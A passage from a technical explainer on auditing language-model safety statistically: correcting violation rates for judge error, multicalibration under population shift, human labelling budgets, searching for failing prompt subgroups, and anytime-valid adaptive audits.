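The benchmarks also agreed much better on some groups than on others. The average correlation between their rankings of the models was 0.84 for fraud, where 1 is perfect agreement, but 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. A limit on "privacy violations" therefore means little unless the developer also specifies the prompts, the judge, the judge's full instructions and the threshold. An auditor should set these before the audit, along with the groups.

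### When the population changes

A developer might measure a judge's errors on last month's prompts and use them to correct this month's violation rates. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works if the violation rate has changed, as long as h and f have not. But if the judge's errors differ between groups, a change in the mix of groups changes the average h and f, even if the judge stays the same.

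In *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (2026), Linder, Leeper and colleagues prove that multicalibration can avoid this error. The developer converts each verdict into a calibrated risk score and averages the scores instead of counting flags. In the example, 28.8% of the flagged medical answers are violations, so every flagged medical answer gets a score of 28.8%. A flagged crime story gets 7.5%, and an unflagged response in either group gets 0.2%.

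The table compares four methods, all fitted to equal numbers of medical answers and crime stories. The true violation rate is 1% in every column.

| Method | Medical questions | Crime stories | New mix with 90% crime stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting flags | 2.8% | 10.7% | 9.9% |
| Correction with average error rates | −4.4% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| Scores calibrated on all responses together | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
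| Scores calibrated within each group | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

To see why the last method works, let w(x) be how many times more common prompt x is in the new population than in the old one. If the change affects only the shares of the listed groups, w(x) is a weighted sum of their membership rules, Σ a(g)·g(x). With s as the risk score and y as the true label (1 for a violation), the error of the average score in the new population is

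E[w(x)·(s − y)] = Σ a(g)·E[g(x)·(s − y)]

The expectations are taken over the old population. If the score's multicalibration error is at most ε, each expectation on the right is between −ε and ε, so the total error is at most ε·Σ|a(g)|. When crime stories grow from 50% to 90% of responses, the weights are 1.8 for crime stories and 0.2 for medical questions, so the error is at most 2ε. If a group grows from 0.5% of responses to 50%, its weight is 100. With ε = 0.001, the estimate could then be wrong by about 10 percentage points.

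The method mainly requires that the listed groups capture how the population changes, and that responses with the same features remain as likely to be violations as before. A new jailbreak could break the second condition without changing the topic or language of the prompts. Linder and colleagues also stress that the calibration data should cover the main features on which future populations may differ. For example, if a judge is calibrated only on English, the method's guarantee does not extend to Somali.

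In their simulation, standard methods became more biased as the population changed, while the multicalibrated estimate's bias stayed near zero. They also estimated employment across US states from census survey data, and used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced bias in both cases. Neither application involved unsafe responses, so it is less clear how well the method works for violation rates near 1%.

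An alternative is to reweight the labelled data to resemble each new population, which requires data from that population. Ye and Li cite earlier experiments in which multicalibrated predictors did about as well as reweighting and often better. Multicalibration can also improve the judge's individual verdicts. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to judges that choose the better of two responses and reports less bias and higher accuracy on five datasets.

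### How much human labelling remains

Multicalibrating a judge takes human labels from every group, so it doesn't remove the need for people. But a judge can show them where to look. Suppose a judge labels 100,000 medical answers and flags 2,780. People then review a random 500 of the flagged answers and find 144 violations, and a random 2,000 of the others and find 4. The estimated violation rate is

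2.78% × 144/500 + 97.22% × 4/2,000 ≈ 1.0%

People check random samples of both what the judge flags and what it passes, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate. A more accurate judge makes the estimate more precise.

Ameur and colleagues recommend random human audits of this kind as the default whenever there is a budget for them. They assign more human labels where the judge's verdict leaves more doubt. Under their rule, about 22% of the human labels in the medical group would go to the flagged answers, although these are less than 3% of all answers in the group. For the same precision, the audit would then need about a third as many human labels as a purely random one in the medical group, and about half as many for the crime stories, where the judge is worse.

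They also tested estimating the judge's error rates for many narrow groups instead. They divided agents' runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. Even with 4,800 human labels, about a fifth of the runs fell in groups with too few labels to estimate the judge's errors, and the final estimates were off by 7.7 percentage points on average. A random human audit of 12% of the runs had an average error of about 2 points.

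The judge saves little human review when a developer makes no assumption about what it misses and wants to show that a very safe model's failure rate is below 1%. People still have to check nearly 300 unflagged responses for one group, or close to 690 per group for 50 groups.

A developer who can estimate h from known violations can do better. Suppose the judge flags 220 of a group's 10,000 responses, and people confirm 20 of these as violations. In a separate test, the judge catches 40 of 50 known violations, so h is about 0.8. The estimated violation rate is then 0.2% / 0.8 = 0.25%. Allowing for chance in both steps, the true rate is below about 0.43% with 90% confidence. This takes only 270 human labels, but the estimate is reliable only if the 50 known violations are typical of those in the group. If people wrote obvious examples for the test, the judge would probably catch more of them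 than of the real ones, and the estimate would be too low.

Dobi and colleagues therefore draw their human-checked examples from the same kind of weighted sample as the audit. They normally report the uncorrected rate, but suggest correcting it when the judge's false-flag rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured violation rate. In the medical example, the judge's false-flag rate is far above that threshold.

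Human labels contain errors too. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless responses as violations, a perfectly safe model has a 78% chance of at least one apparent violation in 299 responses. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that comparing a judge with imperfect human labels measures its agreement with the annotators, not its accuracy. Auditors can correct for the annotators' errors if they know the error rates and the errors are independent of the judge's. Independence is doubtful when the same responses are hard for both the annotators and the judge to label. In a small audit, a second reviewer can recheck every apparent violation.

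A developer can estimate a group's violation rate without labelling a random sample of responses if it already knows the overall rate and has a random sample of all violations. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, estimate calibration error within groups from a sample of known violations and a sample of unlabelled cases. The same reasoning gives a group's violation rate. If 1% of all responses are violations, and a group with 5% of responses accounts for 20% of the violations, its rate is 1% × 20% / 5% = 4%. User reports are a poor substitute for the random sample of violations, since Dobi and colleagues found that they correlated only weakly with the measured rates.

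Developers can reuse human labels when they change the judge or its instructions, because the labels describe the responses. They can run the new judge on the same responses and estimate its errors again. When they change the model under audit, they need human labels for the new model's responses, because it may fail in ways the judge is worse at detecting.

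## How can an audit find failing groups that nobody has named?

A model can stay within a limit in every group on a developer's list and still fail on a combination of those groups. There are often too many combinations to check one by one, but an auditor can search them by training a classifier to predict which prompts lead to violations. The auditor then has to use new prompts to test any group the search finds, because a wide search usually turns up some groups that look bad by chance.

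### Failures hidden in combinations

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts all Black men and white women and nobody else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender. It therefore looks fair on race and on gender separately, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not it is intentional.

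*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes a case in which five Black women sued General Motors. The evidence showed that the company's seniority system harmed Black women hired after 1970, but did not show discrimination against women in general. The court refused to let them sue specifically as Black women, and the judge worried about how many protected groups might follow.

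The same can happen with prompts. Suppose ten yes/no attributes describe each prompt, such as whether it is in English or mentions a child, and each is true half the time, independently of the others. There are 1,024 possible combinations of all ten. A model that always fails on one combination and never on the others has a violation rate of at most 0.2% in any group defined by a single attribute, so it meets a 1% limit in every such group.

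A group can require, exclude or ignore each attribute, so ten attributes define 59,049 groups and 40 define about 12 billion billion. Kearns and colleagues point out that the main obstacle is the computing time needed to check every group, rather than the amount of data. Estimating the rates for all combinations of d attributes to within ε, measured as a share of all prompts, takes about d/ε² examples. For ε = 0.01, that is about 100,000 examples with ten attributes and 400,000 with 40.

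### Finding the worst group by training a classifier

Kearns and colleagues measure how far a group departs from the overall rate, and multiply this gap by the group's mass so that tiny groups, whose rates nobody can estimate, count for little. For violations, the quantity to maximize is

μ(g)·(r(g) − r)

An auditor can also treat any group as a prediction that every prompt in the group leads to a violation and no other prompt does. The auditor can score this prediction by balanced accuracy, which gives violations and harmless responses equal total weight, so guessing scores 50%.

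1. The prediction catches a share μ(g)·r(g)/r of all violations.
2. It wrongly flags a share μ(g)·(1 − r(g))/(1 − r) of all harmless responses.
3. Balanced accuracy is one half plus half the difference between these two shares, which simplifies to

1/2 + μ(g)·(r(g) − r) / (2r(1 − r))

The overall violation rate r is the same whichever group is flagged, so the worst group is also the best predictor of violations. Suppose a model fails on 40% of prompts in a group with 2% of traffic and on 0.1% of all other prompts. Flagging the whole group catches 89% of the violations and wrongly flags 1.2% of the harmless responses, for a balanced accuracy of 94%. Conversely, if any rule has a balanced accuracy above 50%, the prompts it flags have an above-average violation rate.

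Balancing matters because violations are rare. Without it, a rule that never predicts a violation has 99.1% accuracy, higher than the 98.7% of a rule that flags the failing group.

Researchers call the task of finding such a rule weak agnostic learning. It is weak because the rule only has to beat chance by a small margin, and agnostic because it doesn't assume that any available rule predicts perfectly. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing and weak agnostic learning are equivalent, so an efficient method for either gives an efficient method for the other. Their proof covers the case where accuracy is measured in the ordinary way and the decisions go each way half the time.

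### When the search is feasible

The equivalence also means that known limits on learning apply to auditing. Suppose some rule of the form "A and B and C" correctly labels 99% of a set of examples. Earlier work cited by Kearns and colleagues proves that even finding a flat boundary that labels 51% of them correctly is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it on every dataset unless P = NP.

Real datasets are rarely this difficult. The equivalence holds for each dataset, so an ordinary learning method that predicts violations well on one dataset also works as an auditor there. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search data on communities and crime for groups defined by flat boundaries over 18 attributes. They found that standard training can produce unfairness to groups defined by combinations of attributes on real data as well as in invented examples.

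Hsu and colleagues object that such shortcuts come with no guarantee. An auditor can use new data to confirm a failing group that a classifier finds, but when the classifier finds nothing, there may be no such group or the classifier may have missed it.

They also show that if the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, an efficient algorithm can get as close as desired to the worst group among those cut off by a flat boundary through the centre of the data. But every such group contains half of the data, so the result does not help with rare groups. Hsu and colleagues prove that when the flat boundary can be in any position, no efficient algorithm can guarantee anything useful, even if it only has to determine whether a failing group exists. Their proof assumes that learning with errors, a problem used in cryptography, is hard.

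### A procedure for language models

The search for failing groups of prompts could work as follows:

1. Draw prompts at random from real traffic, collect a response to each and label it.
2. Describe each prompt by features that are known before the model answers, such as its language, topic, length and embedding.
3. Set half of the data aside. On the other half, train a simple classifier to predict violations, with equal total weight on violations and harmless responses.
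4. Turn the classifier into a rule. Each branch of a small decision tree is already one, such as "in Portuguese, about medicines and over 50 words". With embeddings, someone has to read the prompts that the classifier flags and describe what they share.
5. Check the rule on the data set aside, and drop it if the violation rate there is close to average.
6. Collect fresh prompts that fit the rule and audit them like any group named in advance, including the corrections for judge error.

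The search needs enough violations from the group. If the training half has 20,000 responses, the group with 2% of traffic supplies about 160 violations and all other prompts about 20, so almost any classifier would find it. A group with 0.05% of traffic and the same failure rate would supply about four, compared with 20 from other prompts, and could easily be missed. A classifier also can't find a group that its features don't describe.

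The labels have to describe the responses of the model under audit. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected responses from seven models to 6,000 prompts. More than half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.7% of the responses were harmful, so a classifier trained on the prompt labels would mostly find prompts that the models handle safely. The failures also differed between models. Of the 509 prompts on which at least one model failed, only 18 made all seven fail. Another 43 made all three of Google's Gemma models fail but no other model.

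### Tools that look for weak groups

Machine-learning researchers call this search slice finding or slice discovery. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that early methods relied on existing data labels, which may not include the category that matters. Newer tools use language models to propose categories.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions in an existing test into a tree of skills. A language model describes the skill each question needs, a clustering algorithm repeatedly splits the questions by these descriptions, and the language model names each branch. EvalTree reports a branch as a weakness if the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold on that branch and on every large enough sub-branch. So if a model does badly only on abstract algebra, EvalTree should report abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole.

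On a mathematics test, GPT-4o mini answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements correctly, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyze geometry. Accuracy improved 2.5 times as much with training data aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found as with general mathematics data. But Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of branches they test, so some reported weaknesses may be due to chance.

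*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes new questions instead of sorting old ones. At each step, it either tries a new topic or varies an earlier question, favouring directions that have produced many errors or that it has rarely tried. It then clusters the errors, and a language model describes what each cluster has in common. The describing model also receives similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, to help it find where the weakness ends. For four tested models, errors on existing tests formed between two and six clusters, while the errors ProbeLLM found formed between 10 and 19.

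ProbeLLM's clusters can suggest where a model fails, but an audit can't yet measure them as groups. The clustering uses the model's mistake as well as the question, so nobody can tell whether a new prompt belongs to a cluster until the model has answered it. An auditor has to turn the cluster's description into a rule about prompts, then count successes as well as failures. ProbeLLM's error rates, between 31% and 90%, come from questions chosen to provoke errors, so they are little evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use. The system also uses only questions with checkable answers, so applying it to safety would require a judge.

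An auditor who has noticed a few similar errors may want to know how far the pattern extends. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduce the labelling this takes by repeatedly asking a person to label the example that a classifier is least sure of. They tested this on online comments, using the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B as features. With 250 labels, 2% of those available, a small neural network recognized comments in a group called "disagree", which is based on readers' reactions, with 85.8% accuracy.

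A simpler classifier needed only a few hundred labels for groups based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians, probably because these comments share vocabulary. For some groups based on reactions, it barely improved even with 1,000 labels. All these groups already had human labels, so the experiment shows how few labels an auditor may need to map a suspected group. It doesn't test whether the method can find a group nobody suspected.

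### Telling real groups from lucky ones

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shows how easily a search can mislead. Its method, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long. On half of the data, it compares the error rates of examples with and without each property. It then randomly reassigns the yes/no labels many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. JANUS retests properties with clearly larger differences on the other half of the data, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least 10 percentage points.

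In a test built to contain a strong pattern, Claude Haiku 4.5 looked up codes in linked tables. It got 65% of questions wrong when the answer took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern, four combinations that included it, and one other property.

On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed none of the 48 properties it tested. SliceLine, an older search tool, reported groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on one benchmark (44% overall) and 85% to 93% on the other (51% overall). Some of those groups may be real, but large differences can disappear on new data. In a related analysis, one property changed the error rate by 36 points in the first half of the data and by 5 points in the second.

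The negative results are weak evidence that the model has no failing groups, because the samples contained only 115 and 150 questions. In simulations with samples of this size, Repantis and colleagues found that JANUS detected a true difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to detect it 80% of the time.

An auditor can make this kind of check without JANUS by using the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard correction for testing many patterns. It confirmed the same six properties at a comparable setting. In simulations with no real patterns, it falsely reported one about 1.5% of the time, compared with 2.6% to 8.5% for JANUS.

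### Choosing the next prompt during the audit

When experts have to label every response, auditors often try only 10 to 50 prompts and decide where to look next as results come in. This is an efficient way to find failures, but the usual statistics assume that the auditor fixed the sampling plan and the number of prompts in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a test that remains valid without such a plan. It compares two opposed hypotheses:

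- **The model's hypothesis:** the success rate meets the target in every group above a minimum size, such as 5% of prompts.
- **The auditor's hypothesis:** within a budget of m prompts, the auditor's way of choosing groups will settle on ones that miss the target.

Evidence against the model's hypothesis shows that the model fails somewhere, but evidence against the auditor's hypothesis shows only that it passed this audit.

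The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a group that looks weak, draws a random prompt from it and checks the response. Suppose the target is 90% success and the auditor bets that the true rate is 70%. Each result multiplies the stake by its probability under the auditor's guess divided by its probability under the target:

- a failure multiplies the stake by 0.30 / 0.10 = 3
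- a success multiplies it by 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78

If the group just meets the target, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. If the group does better than the target, the auditor loses on average. The auditor can't make these bets profitable on average by choosing which groups to bet on or when to stop, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So if every group meets the target, an auditor who reports a failing group only when the stake reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of reporting one wrongly.

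Three failures in a row raise the stake to 27, which is past the threshold. Six failures among 20 responses also pass it, with a stake of about 21.6. If 30% of responses in the chosen groups are failures, the auditor needs about 20 responses on average to pass the threshold.

A poor guess of the failure rate can make the audit miss a failing group. A group that fails 15% of the time misses the target, but a bet on 30% failures would tend to lose money on it, because that bet tends to gain only when the true failure rate is above about 19%. The version that worked best in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues therefore updates the guess after each response. It also spreads the stake over different starting times, because an auditor may need a while to find a weak group.

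In one experiment, researchers simulated a system that answered science questions and made it worse at chemistry to varying degrees. An auditor who already knew the failing group needed as few as 15 to 25 responses to detect the failure. Auditors who had to find the group needed more responses, but those who adapted to earlier results detected failures much more often than those who followed a fixed plan.

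The other main experiment used a language-model system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the 83% target, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The auditor had no access to the categories, but it learned from embeddings to concentrate on those with low agreement.

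These experiments used automated auditors and fairly high failure rates, and did not test safety. A rejection shows only that a failing group exists, so the auditor still has to define the group and measure its failure rate on fresh prompts.

### What passing the audit means

It takes longer to show that a model passes an audit than to show that it fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget of m prompts runs out, no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can do better than chance, because the auditor might still find a failing group. After that, the auditor can bet on success. With a target success rate of 90% and a guess of 97%, each success multiplies the stake by only about 1.08, so it takes 40 successes in a row to reach 20 times the starting stake.

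Passing an audit rules out failing groups above a certain size only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find such a group whenever one exists. A strategy that keeps sampling everywhere and learns from the results can meet this condition, but an auditor who checks only English prompts would never find a group that fails in Somali. Even when the condition is met, the proof holds only in the limit as the budget grows without bound, so it does not cover an audit of 50 prompts.

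A weak auditor therefore makes a pass more likely and less informative. In the science experiment, audits with a fixed plan often passed systems that had a failing group. The tests were statistically correct, since those audits had not found the group, but a developer could easily mistake a pass for evidence of safety.

### Why some sets of prompts cannot count as groups

Zhou and colleagues define the model's hypothesis to cover every possible set of prompts above the minimum size, including the set that the model failed. In the clinical data, the system and the annotators disagreed on 12% of 2,268 comparisons, well above the 5% minimum, so the hypothesis, taken literally, was false before the audit began.

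The auditor therefore has to restrict which sets count as groups, for example to those that a short rule can define. Otherwise the requirement is little more than a stricter limit on the average, like the limit on the worst 5% of costs. Kearns and colleagues criticize an earlier method for risking overfitting by searching all possible subgroups, and they require the collection of groups to have a limited VC dimension. With 20 yes/no features, rules that use at most three of them define 9,920 groups. With a Bonferroni correction, showing that all of these groups are within a 1% limit takes 1,214 violation-free responses per group, compared with 299 for a single group. More complicated rules could reveal more failures, but would also require more data and produce more false alarms.

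### Auditing a risk score

Combinations of groups cause a different problem in audits of risk scores. A natural measure of multicalibration error is how far the score would have to move, on average, to become calibrated in every listed group at once. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that in some cases no finite sample is enough for an auditor to estimate this distance.

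Their proof uses three equally common kinds of case, which could be the following prompts:

| Kind of prompt | True violation rate | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| English, medical | 80% | 50% |
| Non-English, medical | 20% | 50% |
| Non-English, not medical | 80% | 50% |

If the listed groups are medical and non-English prompts, the score is perfectly multicalibrated, because the average violation rate in each group is 50%. If the rate in the last row were 80.001% instead, the average for non-English prompts would be 50.0005%, while the average for medical prompts would stay at 50%. Non-English medical prompts belong to both groups and can't be scored both 50% and 50.0005%, so the only score calibrated in both groups would be the true rate for each kind of prompt. The distance to the nearest multicalibrated score would jump from zero to 30 percentage points. The change in the rate can be arbitrarily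 small, so no fixed sample size can always tell the two situations apart.

An auditor can instead measure the score's distance from calibration within each group, weight each distance by the group's mass and report the largest result. This measure barely changes in the example, so an auditor can estimate it from a finite sample. But it stays near zero even when the nearest multicalibrated score is 30 points away. The guarantee for filtered responses uses a sum of gaps that is also computed one group at a time, and an auditor can estimate that sum if the score has a limited number of levels.

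Derhake and colleagues show that adding every overlap between groups to the list removes the jump. Non-English medical prompts then need a score of 20% in both situations, so the distance is about 30 points in both. However, k groups can have up to 2^k combinations, so in the worst case the audit needs far too many samples. The audit is feasible if the list is short or if most prompts fall into a few of the combinations.
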